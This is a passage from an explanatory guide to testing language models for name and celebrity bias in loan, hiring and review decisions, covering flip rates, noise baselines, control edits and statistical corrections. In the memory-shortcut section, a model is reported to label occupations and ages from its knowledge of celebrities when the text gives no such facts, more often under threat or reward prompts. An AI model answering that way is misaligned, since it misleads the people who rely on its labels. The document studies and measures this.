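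One panel of this kind can show that a model treats Charles Manson differently from Fred Rogers, but not that it treats notorious people differently from admired ones. The model might treat anyone named Fred more favorably. To draw the broader conclusion, the tester needs many pairs of admired and notorious figures, each matched in the same way.

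## Measuring a change and telling it from noise

After the tester runs the loan file under every name in the panel, the scores and decisions differ a little from name to name. Some of those differences would have appeared even if every copy had said Daniel Mercer. The tester therefore needs a measure of how much a name changed the decisions, and a noise baseline, which is how often decisions change when the tester reruns the file unedited or with only a meaningless edit.

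### Measuring a change in scores

Prabhakaran and colleagues defined four measures for their test of controversial names in online comments. In the table, f(x) is the model's score for the original text, and f(xₙ) is its score for the same text with the name n put in.

| Measure | Calculation | Use |
|---|---|---|
| ScoreSens | Average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all texts, for one name | Whether that name raises or lowers scores |
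| ScoreDev | Standard deviation of f(xₙ) across the names, averaged over texts | How widely scores typically spread |
| ScoreRange | Highest f(xₙ) minus lowest, averaged over texts | The gap between the best- and worst-treated names |
| LabelDist | Of the texts that get a label such as "toxic" in either version, the share that get it in only one, averaged over names | How often a change in score changes the label |

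Their toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90, "I hate Katy Perry" at 0.80, "I hate Taylor Swift" at 0.74 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. The range is 0.21 and the standard deviation about 0.08. A website that hid every comment scoring 0.75 or more would hide the sentences about Timberlake and Perry and leave the other two up. With a cut-off of 0.65 it would hide all four, so the differences in score would not affect how it treated them. ScoreSens also requires a score for the original sentence, "I hate her". If that score were 0.75, an invented figure, ScoreSens for Rihanna on this sentence would be 0.69 − 0.75 = −0.06.

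LabelDist is easy to misread because it leaves out every text that the model never labels toxic. Suppose a model labels 10 of 1,000 comments toxic. After a name is inserted, 8 of those keep the label, 2 lose it and 1 other comment gains it. Eleven comments had the label in at least one version and 3 of them changed, so LabelDist is 3/11, or 0.27. But only 3 of the 1,000 decisions changed, a flip rate of 0.3 percent.

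In the 2019 experiment, the average range across names was 0.10 to 0.12 for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.36 to 0.42 for sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1. Individual names had smaller average effects. On Reddit comments, some raised the toxicity score by a little over 0.03 and others lowered it by almost 0.02. LabelDist was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the cut-off, which the researchers took to mean that roughly 10 to 40 percent of the comments labelled toxic could flip. These figures describe two classifiers from 2019, so they are a poor guide to current language models.

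In the experiment, names changed the toxicity score more in comments that had few other signs of toxicity. Similarly, a name probably affects a loan decision more when the file shows a middling income and a patchy payment history than when it is excellent or hopeless, so the test should include some borderline files.

A weakness of ScoreRange is that noise makes it grow with the number of names. Suppose no name has any effect, but each name's average score contains random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest and lowest averages will typically be about 2.1 points apart with four names, and about 3.3 points apart with the thirteen names in the loan panel.

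### Flips and net shifts

Suppose the bank has 400 loan files and runs each one once as Daniel Mercer and once under a probe name. The results, which are invented, look like this:

| | Approved under the probe name | Rejected under the probe name |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved as Mercer** | 233 | 15 |
| **Rejected as Mercer** | 7 | 145 |

The decision changed in 22 files, a flip rate of 5.5 percent. The approval rate fell from 62 to 60 percent, a net shift of 2 percentage points. The net shift is smaller because the 7 flips to approval cancelled out 7 of the 15 flips to rejection.

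Many individual answers can flip even when the net shift is near zero. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether short texts contained bias or stereotypes, before and after adding another detail about the people described. When they added "male" to texts about race, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 score, a measure of how well it classified the texts, rose only from 0.664 to 0.667. But 23 percent of its correct answers became wrong, and 28 percent of its wrong answers became correct.

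To judge whether the 2-point fall in approvals could be chance, the tester can look at the 22 files that flipped. If the name had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7 is

p = 2 × P(7 or fewer heads in 22 tosses) ≈ 0.13

This is the exact McNemar test. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in eight, so the result is weak evidence that the name lowers approvals. With 22 flips, the split must be at least as uneven as 17 to 5 to meet the usual 5 percent standard.

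Suppose the tester also makes a harmless edit to the same 400 files, such as replacing Daniel Mercer with another ordinary name, and 18 decisions flip. The probe name flipped 22, and a difference of four could easily be chance. Without this control, the tester might have reported that the probe name changed 22 of the 400 decisions.

The loan panel's twelve comparisons raise the risk of a false alarm. If no name had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. A common remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The tester sorts the twelve p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/12, the next with 0.05 × 2/12, and so on. The tester then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and counts that result and every result with a smaller p-value as significant.

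Many versions of one file also should not be counted as many applicants. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used groups of eight name variants in a hiring simulation and treated each group as one observation in its statistical tests. Counting every pair of names separately would have made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

The simplest way to get a noise baseline is to send the same file again. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Instability Floors* with sixteen invented patient cases. A language model worked through each case in several steps and made six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. The researchers ran each case ten times, unchanged, and compared every pair of runs. In their main model, the decision differed in 8.7 percent of pairs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent,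 and neither a model's size nor its developer predicted it.

The noise also varied widely within the main model. Its decision on intensive care differed in 2.2 percent of pairs, but its decision on whether to advise caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria, differed in 17.9 percent. Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 came out the same all ten times, so the other 21 produced all the noise. A bank's noise baseline will likewise depend on how many of its files are borderline and how clearly the prompt defines the decision, so the tester has to measure it on the same files and with the same question as the name test.

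An early pilot by the same team shows how a test without a baseline can mislead. When the researchers changed the patient's description to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, 6 of 24 decisions flipped. When they resent the original description, 5 of 24 flipped. They later found that this baseline was itself flawed, because one prompt in the reference version contained extra wording.

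#### Why flips are a poor way to find small effects

Bellibatlu and colleagues also worked out how a real effect changes the flip rate. Let p be the probability that the model approves a file as Mercer's, and q the probability under the probe name. Two runs as Mercer disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs under the probe name with probability 2q(1 − q). One run under each name disagrees with probability

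p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)²

The expected flip rate is therefore the average of the two noise baselines plus the square of the effect.

Suppose replacing Mercer with a celebrity's name raises the probability of approval from 0.60 to 0.70. The baseline flip rates, measured by repeating the prompt with the same name, are 48 percent for Mercer and 42 percent for the celebrity, which average 45 percent. The expected flip rate between the two names is 46 percent, so a 10-point effect adds only 1 point. A tester who measured only Mercer's baseline would, on average, see fewer flips with the name swap than without it and might conclude that the name had no effect.

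The net shift is much better at revealing this effect, because it moves by the full 10 points. Its random error is also easy to estimate. If b is the noise baseline, N the number of files and R the number of runs per file under each name, the error in the net shift has a standard deviation of about

√(b / (N × R))

In the example with 400 files, the control edit gave a baseline of 4.5 percent, so the error is about 1.1 percentage points. The 2-point fall in approvals is less than twice that error. With ten runs per file, the error would be about 0.3 points, and a 2-point shift would be easy to tell from noise. This estimate applies to these 400 files, and results might differ for others.

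Running the same files under both names reduces the number of runs needed. By the formula, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 4,400 runs per name if the runs are independent. With shared files and the 8.7 percent baseline from the medical cases, about 760 runs per name would be enough, because the model decides most files the same way every time.

A large effect is obvious even with a rough baseline. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tested how far cues in a prompt could move a model's choices, and reran the prompts without the cues. On triage dilemmas, the rerun changed the average choice by 1.1 percentage points, while the cues changed it by 15.0. On questions about social stereotypes, the figures were 1.7 and 17.7.

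#### Noise in scores

For scores, the tester can run the same file twice, subtract one score from the other and see how much the differences vary. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which used language models to simulate people answering a survey, did this before changing the gender, job role or education in each person's profile. It measured the effect of a change as

d = average change in score / standard deviation of the changes

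With 100 profiles, repeating the survey without any edit produced a d of about 0.09 in absolute value, so a similar d after an edit cannot be distinguished from noise.

An effect with a large d can still be unimportant. If a name lowers every loan score by between 0.5 and 1.5 points out of 100, d will be large because the changes are consistent, but few applicants will cross the cut-off. The tester should therefore also report the average change in points and the number of decisions that change.

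#### Reducing the noise

Setting the temperature to 0, where a model allows it, removes much of the noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues tried this on four small models running on their own computer. Three stopped giving different answers to the same prompt, and the fourth did so about 89 percent less often. But a model on a hosted service still gave different answers in about 2 percent of pairs, down from 10 percent at temperature 1. Hosted services process requests from many users together, and the mix can slightly change how the hardware rounds its calculations, which can be enough to change a close decision.

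Taking the majority decision from five runs removed 39 percent of the noise in the main medical model. But if a bank runs each application only once, a test that uses majority votes measures a different system from the one its applicants will face. The same is true of a test at temperature 0 if the bank uses a different temperature.

A hosted model can also change without notice. If the tester runs all the Mercer files on Monday and all the Taylor Swift files on Tuesday, an overnight update could look like an effect of the name. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend running the files in random order and recording the time of each run.

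### Choosing a harmless edit

Running the same file several times shows how much the model's decisions vary when the text is identical. A name swap changes the text, and models can react to irrelevant changes. To measure that reaction, the tester needs a control edit that is as similar as possible to a name swap but should not affect the decision.

Synonyms are a convenient choice, but a weak one. In February 2026, researchers tested eleven models on 3,000 short cases in ten fields, including lending, hiring and criminal justice. They made three kinds of edit:

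- A demographic edit changed the person's name or race. In a case about a drug arrest, James Smith became Jamal Washington.
- An authority edit changed the source of an opinion. A recommendation to buy a company's shares came from either a JP Morgan analyst or a retail investor's blog.
- A framing edit restated the same facts in more positive or negative terms.

On average, the demographic edits flipped 2.2 percent of decisions, the authority edits 5.8 percent and the framing edits 5.0 percent. Replacing words with synonyms in 300 control pairs flipped about 5 percent, so on average the authority edits were barely above this noise baseline and the demographic edits were below it. In finance, however, authority edits flipped 22.6 percent of decisions and framing edits 20.4 percent. In lending, the demographic edits flipped no decisions, although the true rate could have been as high as 3.4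 percent.

The researchers also built 200 demographic pairs from the charges, ages and prior offences of real defendants. The demographic edits flipped 7.5 percent of GPT-5.2's recommendations. The rate was 3.7 percent in the invented criminal cases, but that figure combines all eleven models, so the difference may come from the model as well as the cases.

Changing a name flipped fewer decisions than replacing a few words with synonyms, probably because synonyms alter the evidence. "Steady job" and "stable job" mean almost the same thing, but both describe something the model is supposed to consider. A name swap doesn't change the description of the job. A baseline measured with synonyms may therefore be too high for a name test and hide a real effect.

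The same researchers reduced most models' flip rates by having a fixed rule make the final decision, but their test for whether an effect was real has a problem. For each case, they compared the edit with 20 random edits and counted a "win" if it produced more flips than the random edits' average. Their threshold for a real effect was a win rate of 55 percent.

If an edit does not flip a decision, its flip count is zero, which cannot be more than the average for the random edits, so the edit cannot win that case. The win rate therefore cannot exceed the flip rate. The average flip rate was at most 22.6 percent in every field, so the threshold looks unreachable for these results.

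*ICE* (2026) uses a similar formula for a continuous score, which can beat every random comparison and reach a win rate of 100 percent. The February researchers' code may differ from their written description, so anyone reusing the method should check the code first. The flip rates do not depend on the win rate.

#### Controls that are closer to a name swap

A good control edit changes the same part of the text as the edit being tested. Zhang and colleagues added "White" or "Black" to descriptions of people in a task where models had to choose the least biased of several options. As a control, they put "standing" in the same position. Averaged over five models, "White" raised the F1 score by 0.025 and "Black" by 0.102, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. So adding an extra word does not by itself explain the effect of "Black".

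*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) tested search software by comparing swaps such as Emily for Lakisha with three control edits: replacing Emily with an invented word such as Zephyrox, changing "dedicated" to "committed", and changing Harvard to Stanford. None is a perfect control. Universities have social associations of their own, and replacing Emily with Zephyrox also removes a recognisable name.

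For most name tests, the best control is another ordinary name that suggests the same gender and ethnicity. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this control to test embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement. When the researchers changed the race or gender that a name suggested, an average of 46 percent of the top five résumés dropped out of the top five. Swapping names within the same group had a very similar effect. Without the within-group swaps, the researchers could have attributed all of this movement to race or gender, when much of it came from the models' sensitivity to any change of name.

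For the loan file, the tester could replace Daniel Mercer with several other ordinary men's names and use the average flip rate as the baseline for Fred Rogers and Charles Manson.

### Order, answer format and layout

The rest of the prompt can affect a decision as much as the name does. For example, a model choosing between two people may favour the one listed first. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman for decisions such as a promotion or a mortgage application. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped. The models chose the woman 56.4 percent of the time and the first-listed candidate 57.2 percent of the time. The order had little or no effect when the choice would harm the person, as in a layoff or an eviction.

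If a tester always listed Taylor Swift first, the order alone could make her win 57 percent of comparisons. Running every pair in both orders separates the effect of her name from the effect of her position. Suppose the model chooses her 62 percent of the time when she is first and 48 percent when she is second. The average is 55 percent, so her name adds 5 points to an even chance, and her position adds or subtracts another 7.

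The order of the possible answers can matter even when there is only one applicant. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested models, including several built to return a choice with probabilities instead of text, on multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Swapping two of the options changed between 0 and 72.6 percent of the choices, depending on the model. For each name, the loan prompt should therefore offer "approve" first in half the runs and "deny" first in the other half.

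#### Ratings, decisions and rankings

In a test by Martin Lukk, models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of these applicants when ranking requests side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four applications.

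The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In the rankings, being listed first had an effect of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender was 0.049. The difference could be due to chance, so the experiment shows that position can matter about as much as the names, but not that it matters more.

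Ranking caused another problem. When the four applications differed only in name, only in hobby or only in neighbourhood, the models ranked them equally every time. The instructions allowed ties, so these results could not be used to tell whether the models preferred some names to others. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore mixed applications of different quality and rotated the groups so that each appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position.

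A mistake in one of their extra checks shows why this balance matters. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names appeared to lose 0.32 points on the five-point scale. But in that part of the experiment, the Black names were on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the applications with White names. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the apparent effect shrank to 0.01 points. In a name test, every name should appear on every file, or at least on files of equal quality.

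#### Typing errors and spacing

Changes that a human reader would hardly notice can change a model's results. Seshadri and colleagues replaced ten random characters in each résumé with characters from neighbouring keys to imitate typing errors. In a separate test, they replaced the line breaks with spaces. Both edits changed the rankings, though generally less than changing the names did. For one embedding model, removing the line breaks moved 73 percent of the top five résumés out of the top five.

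These results come from ranking software, and a language model that reads one loan file at a time may be less sensitive to layout. But a name swap can easily change the layout. If the form pads each field to a fixed width, a shorter name adds spaces, and a longer one may push the next entry onto a new line. The tester should compare the finished prompts character by character and confirm that only the name differs.

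### Checking that the test can detect a change

A test that finds no effect is informative only if it would have detected a real one. To check this, the tester needs a positive control, an edit that should change the decision. In the loan file, they could cut the applicant's income from $52,000 to $22,000 or add three missed payments. If the approval rate hardly changes, the prompt may be faulty, or the files may be so strong or weak that even large edits don't change the decision. A low flip rate for names would then not show that names have no effect.

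A test that detects a drastic cut in income may still miss a small effect, so the tester should also lower the income in smaller steps, to $50,000, $45,000 and $40,000. This shows roughly how large a change must be before its effect can be told from noise. The tester can also use the results to express a name's effect in dollars of income. A bank manager can understand that an insult lowers the approval rate as much as losing $7,000 of income, for example, more easily than an effect given in standard deviations.

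The statistical analysis also needs to be tested. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps of known size in their triage rankings and checked whether their analysis could recover them. It estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but the uncertainty range for both estimates included zero. The analysis could reliably detect the two larger gaps, but it might have missed a real effect as small as the other two.

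## Tests with the names of public figures

A public figure's name could affect a model's decision about an applicant in two ways. The model could treat a fact it remembers about the public figure, such as an occupation, as a fact about the applicant. Or it could rate the applicant higher or lower because of the public figure's reputation, without using any particular fact. Researchers have tested current models directly for the first effect. There is less evidence on reputation, and most of it concerns admired people and universities.

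### Famous first names in early models

In some early language models, a first name was enough to prompt a famous person's surname. *You are grounded!* measured this by giving models short prompts that ended in a first name and recording the most probable next word. After "Donald" alone, the largest version of GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 71 percent. The probability rose to 99 percent when the name came in the opening of a news report, and it was still 34 percent when the sentence introduced Donald as the speaker's best friend.

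The effect depended on the training text. The largest version of GPT-2, which was trained on web pages, including news, completed 51 percent of the names of people in the news from the first name alone. Its predecessor, GPT, which was trained on fiction, completed none. The largest GPT-2 also completed 28 percent of a list of first names from history. That list included Adolf, but the researchers give only a combined result for it.

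First names also affected the tone of what the models wrote. When the largest GPT-2 continued the words "Donald is a", a sentiment model gave its continuations an average negativity score of 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.33 for all the names tested. But Alice scored 0.62, which can't be explained by an association with a politician. A tester who compared only Donald with the average might have attributed the whole difference to Trump.

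To see whether such associations could change an answer, the researchers wrote 26 questions about two people. In one, the first person was good with technology and the second avoided it, and the model had to decide which was more likely to use a personal server for email. The right answer depends on the descriptions, so swapping the names should not change which description the model picks. RoBERTa-large, a model trained to answer questions about a passage, changed its choice in 9.8 percent of swaps, and in 34.6 percent when one of the names was Hillary.

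Further training reduced the problem. After training on an extra set of reading exercises, the same model changed its choice in 17.1 percent of the exchanges involving Hillary. A version trained on puzzles that use names interchangeably did so in 2.5 percent of all exchanges. The researchers suggest that these puzzles taught the model to treat names as generic.

The effect of first names may have disappeared from current models. Wang and Song used control names that shared only a first name with a celebrity, such as Taylor Whitcomb for Taylor Swift. These names never led a model to add a fact about the celebrity that was not in the text. But the controls also had surnames, which may be enough to rule out the celebrity. A form that gives only "Donald" or "Hillary" could still produce the old effect.

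### Facts that the text contradicts or leaves out

A model takes a memory shortcut when it bases an answer on what it has memorized about a named person instead of on the text. Wang and Song looked for memory shortcuts in three commercial models in October 2026. They started with the 1,000 English Wikipedia biographies with the most page views over the previous year and removed five that weren't about an individual. Most of the remaining 995 were about actors, athletes, musicians or politicians.

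For each public figure, they wrote short texts about an ordinary person with the same name. The models had to label the person's occupation, age group, country of residence and gender, using only information that the text stated or clearly implied. The texts came in four versions:

- **Open contradiction:** the text stated facts that were wrong for the celebrity, for example that the person was a 58-year-old plumber living in Winnipeg.
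- **Indirect contradiction:** the text gave the same facts as clues, such as a birth year of 1968 and a job fixing leaking pipes.
- **Missing facts:** the text mentioned only something like a hobby, so the correct label was "cannot determine".
- **Agreement:** the text stated facts that were true of the celebrity.

When a text contradicted what the models remembered about a public figure, none of the three chose the remembered label, even if the contradiction was indirect. There were no such errors among 995 figures, so their true rate for texts of this kind is probably below about 0.3 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mislabelled the occupation in about 6 percent of the texts with indirect contradictions, but none of its wrong answers matched the figure's real occupation.

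When the text left out the person's occupation, age and country, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's occupation in 17.0 percent of cases, the age group in 14.9 percent and the country in 6.8 percent. It never supplied these facts for the synthetic control names. One text mentioned only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled her occupation as entertainment, with the explanation that "Sheryl Crow is identified as an entertainer".

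#### True of the person, but not supported by the text

GPT-5.6 Luna supplied 359 occupations, ages and countries that the texts did not support. Of these, 354 (98.6 percent) matched the celebrity's entry in Wikidata, so checking them against an encyclopedia would have revealed almost no errors.

Wang and Song therefore ask separately whether a label is true of the named person and whether the text supports it, two questions that ordinary accuracy checks combine. The Winnipeg text supports the label "plumber" even though the celebrity is not a plumber, while the gardening text does not support "entertainer" even though Sheryl Crow is one. Only the second question matters for a loan or job application, because the applicant is almost certainly not the celebrity.

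GPT-5.6 Luna's behavior is defensible because most published texts that mention Sheryl Crow are about the singer, and a reader would reasonably assume that a sentence about her vegetable garden is too. One could even argue that the name "clearly implies" an occupation. That argument is much weaker for job applicants, and the famous name also had less effect on the model's answers about them. When Wang and Song presented similarly thin texts as notes about applicants, the famous name increased remembered occupations by 4.4 percentage points instead of 17.0, and remembered ages by 2.9 points instead of 14.9. The wording of the notes and the list of questions also changed, so the label "applicant" may not fully explain the difference.

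#### Which names trigger memory shortcuts

Memory shortcuts depended on the celebrity's exact name. Controls that shared only a first name or a surname with the celebrity produced none, and near-miss names produced them in about 1 percent of cases. Yet when asked directly, GPT-5.6 Luna had linked 79 percent of the near-miss names to the right celebrity. A model can therefore link a similar name to a celebrity without using that link in its answers.

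Wang and Song conclude that the effect occurs only for people the model recognises. The rate was 17.2 percent among 947 recognised figures and zero among the others, but there were only 14 of those. If the model had treated them like the rest, the chance of seeing no memory shortcuts would have been

(1 − 0.172)¹⁴ ≈ 0.07

That comparison is weak evidence by itself. The thousands of control names, which also produced almost no memory shortcuts, support the conclusion much better.

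Lasting fame had a larger effect than a burst of attention. For people whose Wikipedia pages drew steady views all year, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the remembered occupation 30.7 percentage points more often than for synthetic names. The difference was 18.0 points for people with intermittent attention and 7.3 points for those whose page views came mainly in a single month. The effect was also larger for musicians (26.5 points) and politicians (23.6) than for film and television personalities (13.9). Testers who take names from this week's headlines may therefore find a smaller effect than those who choose people with lasting fame.

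Gender followed a different pattern, because a name such as Taylor or Michael suggests a gender whether or not its owner is famous. All three models often inferred gender from ordinary names, even when the text gave no other clue. Wang and Song therefore left gender out of their main measure.

### Pressure and rewards in the prompt

Companies often add instructions to a prompt to make a model work more carefully or quickly. Wang and Song tested three such additions, each a sentence or two long. One told the model to work as fast as possible. Another warned that experts would check its labels and that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project. The third promised a bonus for every specific label but none for "cannot determine".

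The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often GPT-5.6 Luna supplied a remembered fact for a famous name than for a synthetic one when the text gave no information.

| Fact | Standard prompt | Speed | Threat | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Age group | 14.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| Country | 6.8 | 11.0 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

Each number is already a difference between famous and synthetic names, so subtracting one column from another isolates the effect of the instruction on memory shortcuts. For the threat and occupation labels, that effect is 25.7 − 17.0 = 8.7 points. Wang and Song confirmed the effects of the threat and the reward on occupation labels in the 695 public figures they had held back.

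The reward openly favoured guessing, so its effect is unsurprising. The threat is more worrying because it looks like a sensible request for accuracy. But it left unclear how the experts would judge accuracy. If they compared the labels with the facts about Sheryl Crow, "entertainer" would be right and "cannot determine" would lose marks. A company that wants accurate answers should therefore state that they will be judged against the file, not the model's general knowledge.

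Neither instruction had a noticeable effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, which stayed within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Even GPT-5.6 Luna overrode a fact in the text less than 0.1 percent of the time under every instruction. The main risk therefore comes from information missing from the file. The Mercer loan application states the applicant's income and payment history, so a model is unlikely to override either because of a celebrity's name. If the form also asks the model to estimate the applicant's savings or job prospects, and the file contains nothing about them, the name is more likely to affect the answer.

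### Ratings of job applicants

Labels are easier to check against a text than ratings, because the text doesn't include a correct rating. Wang and Song asked the same three models to rate applicants' suitability for a senior leadership role from 1 to 10, based only on a short note. A thin note might mention that the applicant enjoyed baking bread and had adopted a rescue dog. A detailed note gave an occupation, age, location and modest income.

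They also tested whether mentioning a celebrity could help an applicant with an ordinary name. In some notes, the applicant had once met the celebrity briefly at an airport, and in others the applicant was a big fan. The table shows the change in the average rating, compared with an unknown applicant whose note didn't mention the celebrity.

| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
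|---|---|---|---|
| Average for unknown applicants, thin note | 5.00 | 1.08 | 4.70 |
| Famous name, thin note | 0.00 | +0.28 | +0.22 |
| Met the celebrity, thin note | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.19 |
| Met the celebrity, detailed note | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| Fan of the celebrity, thin note | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.11 |
| Fan of the celebrity, detailed note | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.16 |

#### How solid the increases are

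The increase for Gemini 3.8 Flash is the more reliable of the two, at 0.25 points in the first 300 public figures and 0.30 in the 695 that the researchers had held back. GPT-5.6 Luna's increase shrank from 0.36 points in the first group to 0.15 in the held-out group, so its overall increase of 0.22 is probably too high.

That estimate of 0.15 had a 95 percent uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.26, which excludes zero. It failed the planned test because Wang and Song applied a strict correction for making 30 comparisons across the three models. The result is therefore unconfirmed, but it is not evidence that the name has no effect on GPT-5.6 Luna.

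Both increases are small on average, but some names could have gained much more than the average. Gemini gave almost every unknown applicant the lowest possible rating, and it could only give whole numbers. An average increase of 0.28 could mean that 28 percent of the famous names gained one point, or that 7 percent gained four. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 5, the one-point gains would make almost no difference, but the four-point gains could get 7 percent of the celebrities' namesakes an interview.

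#### Fame without remembered facts

Gemini's ratings of these applicants rose even though it never supplied an occupation or age from memory. A test that checked only its labels would have missed the increase.

The results for GPT-5.6 Luna suggest the same thing. It supplied remembered occupations for only about 4.4 percent of the famous names on the thin notes. If those cases alone had produced the average increase of 0.22, their ratings would have had to rise by an average of 0.22 / 0.044 = 5 points, from about 4.7 to nearly 10. More likely, famous names also raised some ratings where the model declined to state an occupation. The model might have used a remembered fact without reporting it, or associated the name with success, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

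A celebrity's full name seems to matter more than either part alone. Using only the first name or surname had no reliable effect on leadership ratings. A name that nearly matched a celebrity's raised Gemini's ratings by only 0.06 points.

#### Why Claude's zero says little

Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave nearly every applicant with a thin note a 5, the middle of the range of scores it used. This may be a sensible response to a note about bread and a rescue dog, and it protects applicants from an unfair comparison. But because the scores barely varied, the test was very unlikely to find an effect.

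To learn more about Claude, a tester would first need a positive control, such as added management experience, that moved the average away from 5. Claude's factual labels are more informative, because the model correctly labelled occupation, age and country when the text supplied them and declined to label them when it didn't.

#### Sentences that mention a celebrity

The airport and fan sentences had no reliable effect on Claude's or Gemini's ratings. Mentioning a meeting with a celebrity raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rating when the note had little detail and lowered it when the note was detailed. On detailed notes, it also raised the model's estimate of the applicant's income by 0.14 on a four-step scale, although those notes described the income as modest.

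These results are harder to interpret than the name swaps because the comparison notes had no extra sentence. Any irrelevant remark might make an applicant look more interesting when the rest of the note is nearly empty, and less professional when it is full. A fairer control would add a sentence about briefly meeting an unknown person at an airport. If that sentence changed the rating by the same amount, the change would not be due to the celebrity.

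### Famous authors of scientific papers

Scientific papers make useful test files because they contain much more information than a two-sentence note, and reviewers are supposed to judge them on their content. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) collected 1,000 abstracts from five fields. For each field they chose 20 famous researchers and assigned each name at random to ten abstracts. Four models released in 2023 and 2024 scored every abstract from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as grammar and the clarity of the research question. They scored each abstract first without any author and then with the famous name as first author.

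They report that the famous names raised scores in all four models, most clearly in Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the design does not rule out two other explanations.

#### The missing ordinary name

The comparison abstracts had no author's name, while the others had a named author who was also famous. A model might give slightly higher scores to any abstract with a named author, perhaps because it looks more complete. Adding an ordinary name to a third copy of each abstract would have separated the effect of fame from the effect of having a named author.

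#### Regression to the mean

Many abstracts already had the highest possible score on several criteria, so a famous name could not raise those scores. Sajeva and Merialdo therefore analysed only the 10% of abstracts with the lowest average scores, but selecting abstracts this way can by itself produce an increase.

Some abstracts are in the lowest tenth because they are poor, and others because one version of the prompt happened to give them an unusually low score. When the prompt changes, the second group's scores will tend to rise. This is regression to the mean, which is also why students with the worst marks on one exam tend to do a little better on the next.

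If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected increase in the lowest tenth is about

1.75 × σ × (1 − r)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores across abstracts, and r is the correlation between an abstract's scores under the two prompts. With a σ of 0.4 points and an r of 0.8, the lowest tenth would rise by about 0.14 points even if the added name had no effect on the average abstract.

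Sajeva and Merialdo ran the models at temperature 0, and two runs with the same prompt gave identical scores. This rules out random variation between runs, but not regression to the mean. Adding a name changes the prompt, and even a harmless change can raise some scores and lower others.

The same problem affects their experiments with invented CVs. To test whether an impressive CV raised scores, they again used the lowest tenth, which would tend to rise anyway. To test whether a weak CV lowered scores, they used the highest tenth, which would tend to fall anyway. Regression to the mean therefore predicts the direction of all three main results.

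Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for low-scoring abstracts rose significantly when a famous name was added, but not when an impressive CV was added. If regression to the mean were large for that model, both increases should have appeared. However, the CV experiment had only half as many abstracts, so it was less likely to detect an increase.

The scores are public, so other researchers could check part of this without running the models again. They could compare the scores for the impressive and weak CVs on all the abstracts, or on the same group of low-scoring abstracts. Any tendency for low scores to rise would then affect both versions about equally and largely cancel out.

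#### A comparison with ordinary names

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues had already run a better-controlled experiment in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025). They removed the authors' names from 330 economics papers and had four models rate the papers from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is) for a leading journal. The models then rated copies of the same papers under the names of ten prominent economists, five men and five women, and under ten randomly generated names. The analysis included papers of every quality, not just those with low scores.

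GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher under the names of the prominent men than with no name. This gap was larger than the gap between its ratings of papers from journals ranked in the top 25 and papers from those ranked 51st to 75th. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 also favoured the prominent economists, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. The random names made no reliable difference, so having an author's name on the paper does not by itself explain the increase.

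The three models that favoured prominent economists gave the women lower ratings than the men. The experiment had only five women and five men, so differences in how famous these individuals are may partly explain the gap.

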